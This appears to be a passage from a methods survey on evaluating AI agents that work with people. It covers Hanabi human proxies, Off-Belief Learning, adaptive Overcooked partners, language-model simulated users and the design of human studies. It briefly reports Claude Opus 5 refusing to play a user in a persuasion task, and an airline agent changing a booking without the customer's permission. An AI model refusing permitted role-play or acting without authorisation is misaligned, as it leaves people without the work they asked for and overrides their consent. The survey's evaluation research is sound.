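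Two statistics describe the style of play. One is the share of a card's two attributes, colour and rank, that a player knows when playing it. It averages 0.44 in the two-player records, and 0.43 and 0.44 for the proxies. The other is how often a player gives a hint when a token is available, which is 0.47 in the records, and 0.45 and 0.48 for the proxies. The three-player figures are also within 0.03 of the records. These checks are weak because an agent could hint as often as people do but mean something different by its hints.

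Play with the imitation policies is a better test of shared conventions. One three-player imitation policy averaged 7.2 with copies of itself but 18.9 in a team with two proxies. An agent trained from the same starting point without the penalty raised its average only from 4.0 to 6.9 when it joined two proxies. The proxies therefore kept conventions that the imitation policy could follow. This result doesn't independently confirm that the proxies resemble people, because the penalty trained them to stay close to that same imitation policy.

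The researchers also reviewed one complete game by hand and judged that 88% of the proxy's moves followed the H-Group conventions. One early mistake was a hint that resembled the usual way to save a 2 but touched both yellow 2s, although the team needed only one. Later, a proxy failed three times to play a blue 3 that a teammate had hinted it should play. The researchers consider most of these mistakes human-like, but a single game can't show how often people make them.

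### Keeping the test partners secret

Dizdarević and colleagues run the proxies on their own server and publish only 3,079 of the human games, because developers who could download the proxies could train an agent to suit those particular networks. The server shows the agent only what a player in its seat could see. A developer registers an evaluation in advance and receives a key for a single run of 1,000 games in each setting. Registration makes it harder to try many versions and report only the best one.

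The run covers every seating, so in some games of the three-player test the candidate agent takes two of the three seats. Part of the score for that test therefore comes from coordinating with a copy of itself. An evaluator who wants to know how an agent fits in with two people should separately report the games in which the agent takes only one seat.

After the games, developers can also have their agent predict the moves in a hidden set of human games. An agent can predict well and still coordinate poorly. Among the two-player agents trained on the public games, the imitation policy predicted human moves best but had the lowest game score, 2.12. The test still helps show whether a high-scoring agent also understands what people are likely to do.

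### How Off-Belief Learning avoids private conventions

The best two-player result came from an agent that had never seen a human game. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, designed its training method to stop agents from reading arbitrary meanings into a partner's moves. The method makes separate assumptions about past and future moves:

1. Choose a starting policy π₀, usually one that moves at random.
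2. Work out what the hidden state could be if π₀ had made all the past moves.
3. Choose the move that earns the most from there if everyone follows the new policy π₁ from now on.

The value of a move a is therefore

Q(a | τ) = E[R + V(next state)]

where the average E runs over the hidden states from step 2, R is the immediate reward and V is the expected later reward under π₁. The new policy chooses each move with a probability proportional to exp(Q/T). A small temperature T makes it pick the best move almost every time.

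In Cat & Dog, Alice can signal an animal with a light or pay to remove the wall so that Bob can see it. Bob treats the light as if Alice had switched it at random, so he learns nothing about the animal from it. Alice takes this into account and removes the wall, because she expects Bob to guess correctly once he can see. If she had simply learned the best response to a random partner, she would expect Bob to guess at random even then, and would have no reason to pay. In Hanabi, players likewise take "green" to mean only that the card is green, but they still give hints because they expect their partners to use the information well.

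Hu and colleagues prove that Off-Belief Learning produces exactly one policy π₁ for a given starting policy π₀ and temperature T. Independent developers who use the same π₀ and T and solve the problem exactly will therefore get the same policy, though neural networks only approximate that solution. Off-Belief Learning also doesn't need a list of the game's symmetries, which other-play needs because it shuffles interchangeable labels during training.

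The first level averaged 20.92 in Hanabi self-play by relying on literal information rather than conventions. Repeating the procedure with this policy as the new π₀ gives a second level, and further repetitions give higher ones. A second-level agent assumes that its partner's past moves were sensible. If the partner passes up a move that looks useful, the agent infers that the partner probably knows a reason against it. Higher levels can therefore read more into a hint than its literal content. The convention gap measures this by comparing actual failures with those expected from literal hints alone.

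### What the challenge scores show

Dizdarević and colleagues tested a level-four Off-Belief Learning agent alongside several other methods. They also tested DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model, once with a basic prompt and once with an explanation of the H-Group conventions. The three-player test has no Off-Belief Learning result because no trained agent was available for it.

| Agent | Two players: mean / median | Three players: mean / median |
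|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level four | 21.04 / 22 | not tested |
| Best response to an imitation policy | 19.41 / 20 | 11.89 / 12 |
| Fictitious co-play | 14.01 / 16 | 11.55 / 6 |
| Other-play | 13.91 / 19 | 12.87 / 18 |
| Imitation, then penalised self-play | 12.76 / 15 | 14.03 / 16 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 / 14 | 6.34 / 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | 9.91 / 0 | 14.62 / 18 |
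| DeepSeek-R1, basic prompt | 5.43 / 0 | 14.38 / 18 |
| Imitation alone | 2.12 / 0 | 3.31 / 0 |
| Proxies with each other, for comparison | 22.76 / 23 | 20.86 / 21 |

Access to more human games makes a large difference. A best response trained with an imitation of the full two-player dataset averaged 22.59, while the one in the table, which relied on the public games, averaged 19.41. This gap is one reason to keep most of the records private.

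DeepSeek-R1 played only 100 games in each setting, while the other agents played 1,000. In the two-player test with conventions, its mean score was 9.91 and its median was 0, which means at least 51 of the 100 games scored zero. The scores totaled 991 points, so the other games, at most 49 of them, averaged at least 20.2. Since no game can score more than 25, at least 40 games must have scored above zero. The team therefore scored zero in 51 to 60 games and did well in nearly all the others, so the mean of about 10 does not describe a typical game.

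With the basic prompt, the same reasoning gives a wider range, from 51 to 78 zeros. The conventions may have helped the team avoid losses, earn more in the games it finished, or both. If the finished games averaged 20 points with either prompt, the number of losses fell from about 73 to about 50. The 4.5-point improvement is probably more than chance, since its standard error is roughly 1.3.

DeepSeek-R1 had the highest three-player average of the tested agents, but only by 0.6 points. With 100 games, the standard error of its average is probably close to one point, so the ranking is uncertain. Its score was still far higher than in the two-player test, and explaining the conventions made almost no difference. Holding two seats in some games may have raised its score, but nobody has tested this.

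The prompts could also have affected the result. The prompt printed in the paper lists three hint tokens and eight lives instead of eight hint tokens and three lives, which contradicts its later statement that the game ends after three lost lives. It also included only the first level of the H-Group conventions, while the proxies had learned from people who also used more advanced ones.

The challenge's documentation site, AH2AC2, links to a public leaderboard for further results. A newer language model should play the full 1,000 games to allow a fair comparison with the other methods.

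### Whom the proxies represent

A high score with these proxies shows that an agent can play with imitations of people who learned one community's conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues argue that this doesn't restrict the test too much, because the H-Group system contains many techniques that players combine differently depending on their skill. That gives the data some variety, but it doesn't represent beginners or people who have developed their own conventions with a friend. DeepSeek-R1's gain from reading the H-Group conventions suggests that the two-player score partly measures knowledge of them, though the Off-Belief Learning agent reached 21 points without that knowledge.

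*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* checks its findings from other hanab.live games against the challenge's public games. This replication can show that a finding doesn't depend on one sample. Researchers would need records from elsewhere to learn whether it holds for people outside the hanab.live community.

The records may also leave out failures. The lowest score in the two-player dataset is 1. If these are strict scores, the data contains no game in which the team lost its last life. Fukushima and colleagues found such losses in about a fifth of the two-person games they took from the same site. Proxies trained only on successful games could be more reliable than the people they stand in for, and an agent tested with them would get little practice in recovering from a partner's mistakes.

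Another weakness is how a proxy reacts to an unfamiliar agent. Dizdarević and colleagues point out that the network's moves depend on the whole game history, so a strange move can change how it plays afterwards. But games between people who share conventions provide few examples of what people do when a partner ignores those conventions. In their work on human-regularised search, Hu and colleagues warn that an imitation policy's response to new conventions is not well defined. An agent trained with such a policy may discover odd moves that make the network play better but would confuse a person. They reduced this problem by also keeping the agent's own play close to human play, and their method did better with expert players than an ordinary best response to an imitation policy. This supports using human models in training, but doesn't show that an agent's scores with a proxy predict its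 scores with people.

Data from people playing with artificial partners would help. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for ad hoc teamwork, includes such data for Level-Based Foraging, a game in which players move around a grid to collect food together. Each person played ten games with partners drawn at random from a set of bots. Proxies trained on these games can learn how people respond to bots more directly than proxies trained on the hanab.live records, in which people play with each other.

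Dizdarević and colleagues leave the decisive test, games between the proxies and live people, to future work. They propose to compare how people play and feel with a proxy and with another person. For evaluation, it would be just as important to test several agents with both proxies and people and check whether both rank the agents the same way. A proxy may fail to identify the best agent even if its average score matches people's, whereas one that scores two points too low with every agent can still identify it.

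### Partners who adjust to the agent

The challenge's proxies don't learn from one game to the next, but people who play repeatedly with the same agent change their approach. If both sides adapt, they can keep switching plans or wait for each other. In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) built adaptive partners to test this in a version of Overcooked.

Two cooks work on opposite sides of a divider and have to make one of three salads without talking. Each salad needs an ingredient from both sides, so they must choose the same recipe. They play five short episodes in a row and can use what they learned in earlier ones. The training has three stages:

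1. Hand-written cooks each stick to one recipe, whatever their partner does.
2. A second group of agents trains with these cooks and learns to adapt to them. These agents usually wait and then follow, choosing a recipe after their partner in 85.5% of episodes.
3. The final agent trains with agents from the second group, which no longer change their policies but still respond to what it does. It learns to take the lead, and commits first in 79.6% of episodes with new partners of this kind.

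In a harder version, there are six recipes and each adaptive partner can make only two. The agent doesn't know which two, so it has to find out from the partner's behaviour. Biswas and colleagues tested a language agent in both versions, using GPT-6.1 Sol with ProAgent, a scaffold that lets the model choose actions such as "chop" while a program handles the movement. They also compared their own agent with PACE, an earlier method trained only with the hand-written cooks, and had 25 people play the easier version with both. The table gives the share of episodes in which the team delivered a dish:

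| Agent | Adaptive partners with the same abilities | Adaptive partners with different abilities | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | 56% | 38% | 52% |
| NestRL | 82% | 77% | 80% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol with ProAgent | 89% | 33% | not tested |

The language agent succeeded in every episode with the hand-written cooks in both versions, so the larger kitchen alone can't explain its drop from 89% to 33% with adaptive partners. A hand-written cook reveals its recipe by starting work on it, while an adaptive partner tends to wait. If the adaptive partner can make every recipe, the agent can pick one and let the partner follow, so the 89% is partly due to the partner's flexibility. When the partner can make only two of the six recipes, the agent has to notice that its choice isn't working and try another.

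The agent did learn over time. With partners of different abilities, its success rate rose from 16% in the first episode to 46% in the fifth. The 33% average hides this improvement, so an evaluator should report each episode separately. A person who works with the agent once will see a success rate closer to that of the first episode, while a regular partner may benefit from the higher rate in later episodes.

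The NestRL agent had learned to test whether its partner could make a recipe by picking up one ingredient, holding it and watching. The partner typically reached for a suitable ingredient after 12 steps if it could make that recipe and after 29 if it couldn't. The NestRL agent had trained with partners produced by the same method as the test partners, though from different random seeds, while the language agent had no such practice. The comparison shows that general reasoning did not make up for this, but it doesn't show which agent would do better with people of different abilities.

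The results with people provide some of the evidence that the Hanabi proxies still lack. PACE and NestRL ranked in the same order with people as with the adaptive partners, and each agent's success rate was similar with both. But a comparison of two agents in one kitchen is too small to establish that the adaptive partners are good stand-ins, especially since Biswas and colleagues trained these partners without any human data. The researchers plan to base future partners on human behaviour. Until then, an evaluator can use proxies built from human records to test whether an agent understands people's conventions, and adaptive partners to test whether it copes when its partner changes plans.

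## Using language models to play the human

A simulated user needs only a prompt that describes who the person is and what they want, while a human proxy needs thousands of recorded games before it can stand in for a person. Evaluators can therefore use simulated users to test agents on tasks that have no records of human behaviour, such as customer service or advising someone as they cook. But unless the evaluator checks the simulated user against real people, its behaviour is based only on the model's prediction of how people act.

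### The parts of a simulated user

A task from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark from 2024, shows what such a prompt contains. A customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If no full-size clicky keyboard with a backlight is available, they would rather exchange only the thermostat. The agent can search and change the shop's database but can't see these instructions. Each part of the simulated user can make its job too easy:

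- **Goal.** If the simulated customer recites everything at the start, including the fallback, the agent never has to ask what to do when the keyboard is out of stock.
- **Private information.** The customer knows the order number. Giving it in the greeting spares the agent the work of finding the order from a name and a postcode.
- **Persona.** The original prompt describes a "detail-oriented" customer who wants everything addressed in one go. Such a customer will remind an agent that forgets the thermostat.
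- **Permitted actions.** The customer can only send messages. A simulated customer who could also read the database might name the exact replacement that the agent is supposed to find.
- **Stopping rule.** The customer leaves when the request seems complete. If the simulated customer checks every item against the prompt before leaving, the agent can infer from each further message that something is missing.

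In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) describe the underlying requirement as information asymmetry, meaning that the user and the assistant must know different things, or the assistant could finish the task without talking to anyone. Removing hints from a prompt takes care. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) cut the words "detail-oriented" from the keyboard task but left in the wish to have everything addressed in one go.

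Some evaluators also plan mistakes for the simulated human to make. In a cooking test in *Interactive Visual Gym* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the software takes control of the simulated cook and makes it skip a step or add the wrong ingredient. The software tells the model playing the cook that the mistake is there to test the assistant, and this model decides whether the assistant has identified the problem. Because the model already knows what is wrong, it may accept a vague warning that a real cook would ignore.

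### Varying how much the human takes part

*HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) varies the amount of human involvement across five levels. At A1 the agent works alone, at A2 it asks for input only at key points, and at A3 the two are equal partners. At A4 the human leads, and at A5 the task depends on continuous human involvement. The human can supply missing information (clarification), correct intermediate results (feedback), and approve or veto actions (control). Wu and colleagues tested five language models in retail, telecom, airline service, research, coding and bargaining.

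In one airline task, for example, a customer wants the cheapest economy flights for the following day. At A1, the agent keeps the original business cabin and changes the booking without permission, so it fails. At A3, it finds out which cabin the customer wants and gets permission before making the change. At A4, it also succeeds but takes 50% more turns.

Across the experiments, an equal partnership completed up to 65.4% of the tasks that failed under full automation and raised the task score by up to 36.7 points. Giving the human more authority than that brought smaller gains, and sometimes losses. Part of the gain comes from the setup of the comparison, because an agent working alone in the airline task has nobody to tell it about the cabin. The difference between A1 and A3 therefore reflects the value of the missing information as well as the agent's skill in obtaining it. To find the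 better partner, an evaluator should compare agents at the same level.

How reliable the result is also depends on the domain. Checking the final booking and the customer's permission is enough to tell whether the airline task succeeded, but Wu and colleagues note that research and coding outputs need human judgement to verify.

In τ-bench, the customer can only talk. τ²-bench (2025), by Barres and colleagues, extends it to dual control, where the agent and user both act on a shared system. The agent may have to persuade the user to do something the agent can't do itself, so the simulated user's competence matters more. If the simulated user carries out every instruction perfectly, the test won't show how well the agent can guide someone who presses the wrong button or reports success too early.

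Interactive Visual Gym goes further, because only the user acts and the assistant can do nothing but watch and advise. Zheng and colleagues built 315 scenarios: 150 in cooking, 75 in household tasks and 90 in phone settings. The simulated users vary in skill, trust in AI, speed and tolerance for interruptions. The assistant learns their speed and tolerance in advance but has to infer the other two traits. Software checks whether the user reaches the goal within

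2 × (T + α)

where T is the length of a run without errors and α is an allowance for the scheduled events. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 53.5% of tasks completed in time. Two language-model judges also rate the quality of the assistant's responses, and in a human study these ratings agreed with participants' preferences 78.5% of the time. That supports the ratings, but doesn't show that real cooks would finish as many tasks.

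### Players with different personalities

*CollabBench* (2026) varies the simulated player's personality in two games. One is a household task in which two players look for objects and bring them to a given place, and the other is based on Overcooked. Its developers produce the players as follows:

1. They prompt several language models with low, medium or high levels of the "Big Five" personality traits, such as openness, and let them play.
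2. They sort the recorded reasoning and actions into clusters of similar behaviour.
3. A language model summarises each cluster as a player profile.
4. Another model plays from each profile, and a language-model judge deducts points when its reasoning doesn't fit the personality or its actions don't fit the reasoning.
5. Experts check the profiles with the highest scores.

Teams that included these players took 9.3% more steps in the household game and scored 23.1% less in the cooking game than teams of standard agents. Some of this loss may come from the players rather than from poor coordination, because an anxious, indecisive cook makes less soup with any partner. A fair comparison of agents therefore pairs each one with the same set of players.

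Training with such players raised a model's average game score by 19.5% and its average score for helpfulness, trustfulness and empathy by 24.4%. The efficiency scores come from the games themselves, but the same procedure produced the partners for both training and testing.

None of the five steps uses records of human play. The filter also favours players who always act in character, although people often don't. *CollabBench* can therefore show that an agent copes with varied partners, but an evaluator would need human data to know whether real players vary in the same ways.

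### The same agent with simulated and real customers

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in all 165 retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, then had 31 language models play the same customers. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout, and software judged success from the final state of the database. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose models, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations. It did worse with four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people or users, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' difficulty following the role-play instructions.

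The transcripts suggest why most simulated customers are easier than human ones. In one task, a person who wanted to return an air purifier typed only a name and postcode when the agent asked for details, and later wrote "I am not sure" when it asked which order they meant. The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave its details in full sentences, volunteered that it had forgotten the order number, and finished in three turns. Across all tasks, 29.0% of the human turns had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's.

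An obvious remedy is to tell the model to act more like a person. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. The new prompt told it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration. They measured the effect on outcomes with a calibration error:

error = Σ wᵢ |sᵢ − hᵢ|

Here the tasks are grouped by difficulty. For group i, sᵢ is the agent's success rate with simulated users, hᵢ is its success rate with people, and wᵢ is the group's share of the tasks. A lower error means the agent's results with simulated users better predict its results with people.

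| | People | Standard prompt | Human-like prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite turns | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of all words that fall in the first two turns | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Turns that express uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Turns that contain a dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Turns that suggest another approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Calibration error | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |

The model became less polite and held back more information, but it overdid the uncertainty and predicted the agent's success less well.

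A simulated user can also give roughly the right success rates without communicating like a person. On the full set of tasks, GPT-4o scored 31.5 out of 100 for similarity to people in communication style, compared with 87.4 between separate groups of people. Yet its calibration error was 0.096, close to the 0.081 between groups of people.

Seshadri and colleagues made a similar comparison with GPT-4o as the agent and participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They chose 18 retail tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, and each participant did four. The agent succeeded in 50.0% of runs with simulated customers and 45.2% with Americans. This difference is small because larger differences at individual difficulty levels partly cancel out, and the calibration error was 15.1 percentage points. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated customers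 but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

Some of these differences would probably have appeared even with perfect simulated users. Seshadri and colleagues set each task's difficulty from five simulated runs, then reused those runs as the simulated result. A task with a true success rate of 30% has about a one-in-six chance of failing in all five runs (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17), which would make it look impossible. Using new simulated runs for the comparison would remove this effect.

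The averages also differed between groups of people. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, falling to 33.4% for those aged 55 and over. The simulated average of 50.0% is nearly the same as the first figure but almost 17 points above the last. Differences between the countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

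Simulated customers can also mislead a developer about what to fix. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of them. In 45 failed conversations with people, they blamed the agent alone for only 24.5%, and the customer was more often at fault, for example through a misunderstanding.

These human results also have weaknesses. The participants were acting from an instruction sheet, and somebody who really wants a new thermostat is less likely to forget it. The automatic check is also strict. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the software marked as failures, so the gap between simulated and real customers depends partly on who judges success.

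### Models that choose more like experts than like ordinary people

*LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates* (Justus and Baber, 2025) compares individual decisions more directly, using a simple game. The game is played on small grids, each with two hunters, one stag and two hares. Catching the stag takes both hunters and earns them 5 points each, while a hunter can catch a hare alone for 1 point. The paper uses data from 30 people with little knowledge of game theory, who each chose a target in 15 grids. Two expert judges and three language models also chose targets in the same grids.

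They measured agreement with the experts by Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of matching choices and pₑ the share expected by chance. In the human choices that they tabulate, 79 of 150 matched the experts', when chance alone would give about 74, so κ is only 0.07. It was 0.60 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.58 for Mixtral 8x22B. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B mostly answered "stag" and agreed poorly with the experts.

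Justus and Baber take the larger models' agreement with experts as support for using them as human proxies. That agreement is a drawback in a test with ordinary partners, because the models made the experts' choices far more often than the 30 people did. The models were also set to give their most probable answer, so thirty copies would mostly behave like one person.

In an example from Justus and Baber, adding "You are risk averse" to the prompt changed the model's answer from stag to hare. They report that such instructions produce a range of behaviour similar to the participants'. An evaluator would still have to find out how many cautious and bold people to simulate. The models also received the distances between hunters and animals as numbers, which removed much of the work of reading the grid. This part of the study compares single choices rather than teamwork, so it can't show whether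 simulated hunters would identify the best partner for people.

### Whether simulated users pick the right agent

The people in both τ-bench studies used only one agent, so those studies can't show whether simulated users rank agents correctly. Dou and colleagues compared nine assistants, using 909 conversations in which 107 people got help with mathematics or with writing a document. GPT-4o played the users and, separately, rated the assistants. With a basic prompt, the rank correlation between simulated and human ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.61 for mathematics and 0.55 for writing. With a profile of the person's knowledge, preferences or habits, it rose to 0.77 and 0.70.

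The profiles came from the same people's real conversations, which a developer testing a new product won't have. Dou and colleagues also tried several kinds of profile and chose the one whose results best matched the human ratings. Each correlation covers 27 combinations of assistant with problem difficulty or document type, so agreement that some problems are harder can also raise the correlation. The ranking of the nine assistants may be less reliable than these correlations suggest.

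*EIBench* (2026) tests how well models respond to people's emotions. It ranked models once with Qwen3-Max as the simulated user and once with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.93. Their correlations with a ranking by human judges were lower, at 0.82 and 0.70. Two models from the middle of both simulated rankings came first and second with the human judges, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 dropped several places. Two simulators can therefore produce similar rankings while sharing the same errors about people.

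The most human-sounding simulator is not necessarily the best one for evaluating an agent. *SimEval-IR* (Zerhoudi, 2026) studied simulated users of search systems and found almost no correlation (0.09, from 48 data points) between how well they passed for human in an automatic test and how correctly they ranked the systems. Similarity to people in how far down the results they clicked was more informative, with a correlation of 0.43 in absolute value. In *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), too, the simulators that best imitated people were not always the best at predicting outcomes. An evaluator should therefore check whether a simulator matches people in the behaviour that affects the task, such as how soon a customer reveals the order number.

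### When the agent and the user are the same model

If one model plays both the customer and the shop assistant, the test is close to self-play, even though it looks like a test with a human. Both copies may interpret an ambiguous phrase such as "the other bottle" the same way, and a third copy acting as judge may approve. Models from the same family may also share such habits, as Shirnin and Kudelya's word game suggested.

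An agent doesn't always score highest when a copy of itself plays the customer. Seshadri and colleagues ran GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks, and it succeeded in 67.8% with a GPT-4o customer, 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The choice of customer changed the score by almost nine points. These results can't rule out an advantage from being paired with a copy, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 may be an easier customer for every agent.

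To separate the two effects, an evaluator needs at least two agents, A and B, and a simulated user from the family of each, a and b. If S is the success rate, the family advantage is

D = [S(A, a) − S(A, b)] − [S(B, a) − S(B, b)]

Suppose agent A succeeds in 80% of tasks with customer a and 70% with customer b, while agent B succeeds in 72% with a and 74% with b. Then D = 10 − (−2) = 12 points, which is an average advantage of 6 points per agent when the customer comes from its own family. If a were only an easier customer, both agents' success rates would rise by about the same amount with a, and D would be near zero.

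Other checks reveal whether a result depends on the simulator:

- **Change the model and read the transcripts.** *MIMESIS* (2026) reports agents' scores with five simulated users from four companies. Claude Opus 5 refused to play the user in a persuasion task. The software recorded zeros, which reveal nothing about the agents.
- **Change the prompt.** When Seshadri and colleagues told GPT-4o to be less polite, the agent's success fell from 50.0% to 46.7%, and 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level of difficulty.
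- **Leave out self-assessments.** The developers of *EIBench* removed the models that had scored themselves before comparing their two simulated rankings.
- **Test with a simulator that the agent did not train with.** Zheng and colleagues trained an assistant with Gemini 3.7 Flash as the user. Its success rate rose by 8.9 percentage points with that user but by only 3.3 in a separate evaluation with Gemini 3.8 Flash, a close relative.

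### A cheap first filter

The main reason to use simulated users is that they cost less than people. In Dou and colleagues' study, a mathematics conversation cost $0.09 with a simulated user and $5.33 with a person, while a writing conversation cost $0.10 and $6.50. A developer can therefore try many versions of an agent on many tasks and repeat the test after every change.

Simulated users are better at separating good agents from poor ones than at ranking agents of similar quality. *AutoSim* (2026) ranked twelve search systems with a simulated user. The rank correlation with a reference ranking from NIST, the US standards institute, was 0.66 (95% interval 0.30 to 0.90). Among the six systems closest in quality, the correlation was 0.33 on the 2023 data and 0.87 on the 2024 data.

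Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulated users, then testing them with people on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain. The developer should report whether the ranking stays the same. The developer should also set a generous cut-off for the human test, because a shortlist of the top simulated scores would have excluded the two models that human judges placed first and second in *EIBench*. An agent should not be rejected for failing a single task in simulation, since GPT-4o succeeded with people in nearly a third of attempts at tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers.

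## Running a study with real participants

Simulated users and human proxies can narrow a list of candidate agents, but only games with people show how well those agents work with people. Human studies can also mislead. One agent may score higher than another because it was paired with better players, because participants played with it last, after they had learned the controls, or because the researchers dropped some of its bad games. A good design rules out as many of these explanations as possible.

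### The TALENTS study

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, tested an Overcooked agent called TALENTS with 119 people. A longer paper, *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), covers the same study. The developers sorted recorded games between software agents into clusters of similar strategies and trained TALENTS to respond to each cluster. During a game, TALENTS uses each cluster to predict the partner's next action, then plays its response to the cluster that currently predicts best. It can switch if the partner changes strategy.

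Each participant played three four-minute rounds, one each with TALENTS, GAMMA and an agent that was a best response to a population of other agents. Like TALENTS, GAMMA trains with computer-generated partners, but it doesn't sort them into types. All three agents learned by reinforcement learning, and none contains a language model. Each person played in only one of three kitchens, with two recipes, orders that expired and food that could burn. After every round, they rated their workload, the fluency of the teamwork, their trust in the agent, coordination and satisfaction.

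Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either of the other agents (p = 0.003 for the overall difference). People also rated TALENTS significantly higher than the best-response agent for fluency (p = 0.02 overall) and trust (p = 0.04 overall). The researchers state that TALENTS outperformed both agents in the ratings, but for fluency and trust they specify significant differences only from the best-response agent.

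You and colleagues, whose generated kitchens came up earlier, ran a much smaller study with 20 local students. The students ranked four agents, also trained by reinforcement learning, across five kitchens. The new agent had the highest average score in every kitchen except the hardest, and the students generally ranked it as the most collaborative. But the paper doesn't report the order of the agents, the pay, any exclusions or a significance test for this study, so readers can't tell whether practice or chance could explain the result.

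### Whom to recruit and how to prepare them

The participants should resemble the agent's future partners, particularly in skill. Beginners may do better with an agent that does most of the work, and experts with one that follows their lead, so researchers who test only one group can pick the wrong agent for the other.

In *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report how experienced the participants in their Overcooked study were. Of the 130 students in the final sample, 70 had never played the original video game, 28 had played but didn't consider themselves skilled, 25 called themselves intermediate and 7 called themselves expert. The sample includes enough beginners to check whether the result holds for them, but too few experts to do the same. Recruiting online gives a wider range of ages than recruiting on a campus.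 The participants in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), recruited through the website Prolific, were between 19 and 72 years old.

Practice keeps the first agent from scoring badly merely because participants are still learning the controls. Li, Zhang and colleagues gave everyone a trial game, and participants in *CooT* (2025) played an unscored warm-up. Biswas and colleagues gave more practice, with one practice episode and then two rounds of five episodes with rule-based agents. After eleven episodes, participants know the controls well, but the results no longer show how newcomers play with an agent for the first time. Participants may also pick up habits from the practice partner, so it should not be one of the agents being compared, or it would have an advantage over the others.

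The evaluator also has to prepare the agents, which may mean slowing them down. The TALENTS kitchen ran at ten steps per second, and the agents could act at every step, while people usually manage three or four actions per second. The researchers slowed the agents to a human rate so that quick reactions alone couldn't raise the score. They warn that this may have impaired the agents' long-term planning. If the finished product will run at full speed, the evaluator needs a second test without the limit.

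### Which agents each person meets, and in what order

In a within-person design, every person plays with every agent. The evaluator can then compare the agents using scores from the same person, and a strong player raises every agent's scores. In a between-person design, each person plays with only one agent, so a difference between agents may partly reflect who played with which. The TALENTS study used a within-person design for the agents and a between-person design for the kitchens. Each participant had to learn only one of the three kitchens, but a difference between kitchens may partly reflect the different groups of people who played in them.

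Playing with every agent takes participants time and patience. In the *CooT* study, they played with seven agents in each kitchen and then ranked them from memory. Li, Zhang and colleagues had each participant play with only two agents in all five standard kitchens: the new agent, COLE, and one of four others chosen at random. This allows a within-person comparison between COLE and each of the others, but with only about 32 people per comparison if the groups were equal. The other four agents can only be compared with one another across different groups of people.

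These studies usually use an agent to represent a training method, but a single training run can turn out unusually well. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* guards against this by using eight agents per method, each trained from a different random seed. Each of its 73 participants was paired with an agent from each of six methods, and the software drew that agent from the method's eight.

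The order in which participants play with the agents matters because people improve as they play and may also tire. If the new agent always comes last, it benefits from everyone's practice. With three agents there are six orders, and the evaluator can assign equal numbers of people to each. With six agents there are 720, so it is more practical to use a small set of orders in which every agent appears equally often in each position and follows each of the others equally often.

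Li, Zhang and colleagues randomised the order of the two agents within each kitchen but kept the kitchens in the same order for everyone. Counter Circuit always came fifth, when people had the most practice, so the researchers didn't compare scores across kitchens.

Balancing the order spreads the benefit of practice evenly, but it doesn't remove every effect of earlier partners. Someone who has just played with a passive agent may take charge of the kitchen in the next round, which could help one agent and hinder another. To check for this, the evaluator can compare the agents using only each participant's first round.

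### What people know about their partner

Participants might favour an agent if they know that the researchers built it. In the *CooT* and COLE studies, people could tell the agents apart only by hat colour. This hides which agent the researchers built, but people may still know that their partner is a machine.

McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, also did not tell participants whether their partner was human. They ran two Overcooked studies in the Cramped Room kitchen, one with pairs of people and one with a person and an agent. People in the first study waited online for a partner. Those in the second saw a simulated waiting room for 5 to 25 seconds and later answered a questionnaire about whether they thought their partner was a human or an AI. The simulated waiting room makes the two studies more alike, since people might play differently if they knew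 which kind of partner they had.

Not telling participants whether their partner is human doesn't guarantee that they hold the same belief about every agent. Fukushima and colleagues cite an earlier Hanabi study in which 41% of the people who played with an agent designed to understand implied meanings thought it was human, compared with 24% for a simpler agent. If people are more patient with a partner they believe is human, the first agent benefits from that patience as well as from its play.

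None of these studies told some participants that their partner was an AI and told others nothing while keeping the partner the same, so they can't show how much disclosure changes the score. To measure this, an evaluator can randomly assign participants to the two conditions. If users of the finished product will know that they are working with an AI, the main study should tell participants too. If researchers conceal that the partner is an AI, they should ask participants what they believed and then tell them the truth at the end.

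### Pay and exclusions

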